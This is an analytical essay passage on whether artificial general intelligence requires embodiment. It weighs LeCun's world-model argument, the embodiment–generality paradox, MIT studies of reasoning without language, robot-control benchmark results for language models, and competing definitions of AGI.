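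Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award and founded AMI Labs, agrees with Zhang's criticism more than with his remedy. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI's next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, not from larger language models. He observed that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026) quotes him as saying that language is easy for machines to understand and the real world is hard.

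His remedy is a world model. At Brown University (2026), he said that it would have to learn from images, video, audio and other noisy data instead of large amounts of text. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that AMI Labs is building such models using the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. This design predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel.

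LeCun supports his case with a calculation, which 杨 reported on 30 November from a recent interview. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At about 3 bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes. A small child has therefore taken in about as much raw data by sight as the model has from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

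The amount of visual data is a poor measure of what a learner can use, because one moment of vision is much like the next. Children born blind receive none of this data and still grow up intelligent. They do have touch and movement, so their case fits Zhang's emphasis on action better than it fits LeCun's figures for sight. The calculation also doesn't measure action, since a camera could record as many terabytes without touching anything.

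The headline summary of the interview says that AI needs "embodied" perception, but LeCun doesn't use the word in his quoted remarks. Tan and Jaiswal found little or no mention of embodiment as a requirement in his work on world models. He came closer to Zhang's view in *Catalyzing Next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), which he co-wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and others, and which Hannas and colleagues cite. The paper argues that most of the work towards general AI lies in matching the perceptual and motor abilities of animals.

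LeCun, like Zhang, sells what he says language models lack. His company, AMI Labs, raised more than $1 billion this year. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes him answering "Absolutely no" when asked whether today's models will lead to human-level intelligence. The interviewer discloses that her firm has invested in his company.

### Whether a body limits generality

Xue and Liu criticize the goal of embodied general intelligence, which many of Zhang's allies share. They argue that embodiment and generality conflict, and call this the embodiment–generality paradox. An embodied agent's physical form limits what it can perceive and do, while a fully general agent should have no such limits. Builders would also have to choose a form, even though people, birds, fish and insects each know the world in a way that suits their own bodies.

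They distinguish two kinds of generality. Digital generality is the ability to solve problems and transfer knowledge across fields, whatever the task or setting. Ecological generality is the ability to adapt to particular physical surroundings. The distinction extends Hinton's idea that digital systems can copy what they have learned exactly, because their software runs on any suitable hardware, whereas a living brain's knowledge is tied to its own body and passes to others only imperfectly.

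Combining both kinds in one machine creates practical conflicts. Computing power used for elaborate reasoning isn't available for quick reactions. Abstract reasoning needs stable knowledge, but a changing environment requires revising it quickly. The two may also require different learning methods and ways of representing knowledge, and Xue and Liu see no clear way to merge them.

Xue and Liu anticipate the obvious objection that humans have bodies and are generally intelligent. They reply that human intelligence is only relatively general, because people can't see ultraviolet light or hear ultrasound, and evolution has shaped human abilities to fit a limited range of conditions.

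This reply concedes too much. Most researchers define AGI as matching human ability, not as being all-powerful. If human generality is relative, then relative generality is enough, and people show that it can coexist with a body. The paradox applies only to a machine that is supposed to do everything in every possible form. Xue and Liu partly accept this. They write that people and animals combine general cognition with physical adaptation, and that engineers might learn from the brain's layered organisation how to do the same. Zhang's layered design is one attempt, and it eases the conflict over computing power.

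Xue and Liu would rather give up the search for one universal agent. They propose agents that each build a world model of their own surroundings and learn its affordances, meaning the actions it makes possible, such as sitting on a chair. Together, these agents might show something like general intelligence.

Their objection is stronger against the idea that intelligence depends on a particular body. The more easily a model such as Tencent's can be moved from one body to another, the less its intelligence can depend on any one of them. Zhang can accept this because he asks for intelligence to connect with a body and prove itself there. Such transfer is harder to reconcile with Zheng Nanning's view that the body is part of the cognitive system.

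## What the evidence shows on the disputed points

Experiments can settle part of this dispute. Neuroscientists can test whether people reason in language, and engineers can connect a language model to a robot and count how often it succeeds. Experiments can't settle what "general" means, and how well Zhang's view holds up depends on that definition.

### Language and logic in the brain

Strong evidence for Zhang's remark that language is not the whole of cognition appeared twelve days before he made it. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), from Evelina Fedorenko's group at MIT and other universities, examined whether people use language to reason logically. They gave non-verbal puzzles to two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, and scanned the brains of healthy volunteers.

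The patients scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They struggled to work out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". In one puzzle they had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and tested their guesses on further lists. One patient found 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40. Neither result differed significantly from those of the healthy comparison group, which had 40 adults according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*. In the other puzzle the patients picked the missing piece of a pattern of shapes. They scored 25 and 26 out of 30, or 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

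The scans tested whether people with intact language use it for logic. Volunteers had to read a syllogism before they could solve it, so the team compared hard problems with easy ones that needed about as much reading. Reading sentences instead of invented words raised the signal in the language areas by about 1.55 percentage points. Finding a rule, compared with applying a known one, raised it by only 0.26 points, and harder syllogisms and patterns made no significant difference. Finding rules and solving patterns activated a different network, which responds to many kinds of demanding tasks, and the harder syllogisms activated a third set of areas.

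The study had only two patients, but aphasia this severe is rare, and one clear case is enough to show that an adult can reason well without grammar. Both patients lost their language as adults, and Kean and colleagues did not test whether language helps a child learn to reason. Their puzzles also tested logic, while Zhang is more interested in space and objects. Fedorenko has told Scientific American that people with severe aphasia also reason well about the physical world.

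虎嗅网's *MIT重磅发现* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the study, went much further and claimed that MIT's scientists had shown AI can't get from language to reasoning, but Kean and colleagues did not conclude this. Their finding concerns a small network in the human brain that translates between words and the meanings held in other parts of the brain. Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025) puts the network at about the size of a strawberry. A language model learns from words, but it isn't restricted to translating between words and meanings. To predict text well, it may also have to develop the equivalent of those other parts of the brain.

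The same commentary describes a second study by Fedorenko's group, which suggests that language and thought can separate in some models that learned mainly from text. The researchers gave six open models more than forty tasks and found that language, logic, physics and social reasoning relied on different groups of artificial neurons. When they switched off the language neurons, a model still reached correct conclusions about physics but worded them badly. When they switched off the physics neurons, its sentences stayed fluent but its conclusions were backwards.

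As for the body, every person in the MIT experiments had one. The study therefore can't show whether reasoning would have developed without it.

### Space and objects

Zhang doubts whether AI models understand space, and RoboColiseum, a simulated arena for robot control, tests this fairly directly. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a contest there that compared four general models with policies, which are programs trained specifically to choose a robot's movements. The general models all used the same control software. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% overall and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon.

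The general models easily beat the specialised policies at understanding space and following instructions. But all four lost to a specialised policy called Paimon at manipulation, which included opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

The policies trained on robot movements did not win the spatial tests, as they should have if a system could learn where things are only by acting. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the general models are probably much larger and their control software gave them depth measurements and a description of the gripper. A better experiment would take two copies of one model, train one on robot actions and the other on an equal amount of video, and test both on unfamiliar objects. Tencent's RxBrain comes closest to this among the models discussed so far, and it had mixed results against a general model. Such scores also only compare models with each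 other, so they don't show how close any model is to human performance.

Zhang also doubts that models know what can be done with objects, and the contest gives him some support. A model recognised a cooking pot but took hold of it awkwardly. When an instruction to grip the handles was added, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. 新智元 concludes that such models lack physical common sense. That seems too strong, because a model that can write a recipe has surely read that pots have handles. It didn't use that fact until it was reminded. Evidently, a model can know something in words and still not apply it when it has to move a hand.

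The best evidence for Zhang's closed loop comes from tests that removed parts of the system. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time rose from 32.5 minutes to 58.3. Without a record of its earlier moves, the system put a block into a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it.

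Four layouts are a tiny sample, but the robot did better when it received feedback on the results of its actions, as Zhang would expect. But the testers switched this feedback on and off in the control software without retraining the model. A system can therefore benefit from such feedback while it works even if it did not learn through it.

### A language model at the controls

For several years, language models mostly gave robots high-level instructions, while other software controlled the movements. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify the exact positions a gripper should move through. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models including π0.5. *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (未尽研究, 2026) reports that Astra had a success rate of 66.3% at direct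 control, or 74.8% with OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first in a harder test in November. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated Unitree humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model attempted each of ten tasks in ten scenes it had not seen before. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

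GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Household chores went much worse. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Clothes fold and slip as a hand moves them, so a plan made from one camera image is soon out of date.

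Each model had five practice runs at each task before the scored attempts. It could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code, and it started each scored attempt with a copy of them. The models therefore learned in a closed loop, by acting and seeing the result, as Zhang says intelligence must. They did so without being rebuilt around a body, though the body they used was simulated and they stored what they learned as text.

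GPT-6.2 Astra may not have worked out the movement of every joint to score 61. Anthropic found that earlier models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. Every model in Artificial Analysis' test walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, including models that did badly elsewhere, which suggests that separate software handled much of the walking. If so, the test supports the layered design that Zhang expects to last, with a language model in the upper layer.

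GPT-6 Astra has also controlled a physical two-armed robot. In a trial described in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), it steered by what it saw and succeeded 90% of the time at a difficult test of selecting objects, compared with 30% for conventional control software. In another set-up, Astra had to choose from a list of ready-made movements described in words, and it succeeded only 25% of the time, although the test was easier. Astra is a language model, yet it did far better when it could look and steer, which is good evidence for Zhang's point that language is only one channel.

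Speed is still a serious weakness. Williams reports that Astra pauses for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, so an object that slipped from its grip would hit the floor before it could react. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that the model is "not very useful" at present, though its abilities had shocked people in the field. Other researchers are divided on whether such models will replace specialised ones or work alongside them.

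AI systems are quickly getting better at robot tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. Most of the tasks that involve real robots remain unsolved.

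Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model (Parada, 2026), represents the specialised approach. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, the humanoid Apollo 2 took metal parts from randomly filled bins and put them into trays in the order the cars needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job. The system succeeded 96% of the time.

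Abel (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a human worker makes almost no mistakes at this job and that a 4% failure rate matters on a car line. Google has not published the number of attempts or how long they took, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The 4% figure also covers only one job. The previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

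The gap between 96% and 61% doesn't show that training through a body works better, because the first figure comes from a real factory job and the second from ten varied tasks in simulation. The preparation also differed. Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of Apollo 2's maker Apptronik, said that a few weeks of additional training had improved performance considerably, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra had five practice runs.

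The two systems also overlap in how they are trained. Vision-language-action models, including Tencent's, usually start out as language and vision models. Google's RT-2, the first of these, then learned from 130,000 robot demonstrations, according to Williams. For Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google added thousands of simulated trials that Gemini 4 Argon, a reasoning model without a body, had generated. OpenAI has rebuilt its humanoid robot laboratory, according to 未尽研究, and Astra's training may have included robot recordings. If it did, Astra's success would be weaker evidence that a system can learn physical skill from text and images alone.

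### Whether "general" includes physical skill

A major recent achievement in abstract reasoning did not require a robot. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

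Levent Alpöge, a person with a body, guided the approach to proving the Riemann Hypothesis, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude almost certainly also had a closed loop in software, running the checker and repairing what failed, and that was enough for one of the hardest problems in mathematics.

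The proof refutes the view that advanced reasoning requires a body of one's own. Zhang doesn't hold that view, and he grants that today's AI is good at logic. Whether the things he says today's AI lacks matter for AGI depends on how AGI is defined.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein later did. A system could pass without a robot, because physicists had already made and recorded the observations.

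Shane Legg, another of the company's founders, sets a lower standard. His "minimal AGI" is an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, and it need not match Einstein. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Legg and colleagues, says that physical skill makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI.

Under Legg's definition, a machine that can't load a dishwasher could still be AGI. A body would be necessary only if the machine could not acquire some ordinary cognitive ability without one. Judging how to pick up a pot could plausibly be such an ability, but a reminder about the handles was enough to correct that failure.

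Hassabis's definition is less clear on this point. The full range of human cognition certainly includes spatial judgement, and arguably the control of movement, since the brain does that too. If it does include movement, proving the Riemann hypothesis can't make up for being unable to load a washing machine, and Zhang is right that today's models lack something a general intelligence must have. If movement belongs to robotics, the laundry results have little bearing on AGI.

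Wang and Sun's review allows a definition of AGI that includes embodiment, which makes a body necessary by definition. Some people in the industry avoid the problem by using a separate term. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes that Wired described Gemini Robotics 2 as a step toward "physical AGI", a phrase that would be redundant if AGI already included physical skill.

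Even the strictest of these definitions leaves open how a system must learn, since a machine could meet it with physical skills it learned mostly before it had a body.
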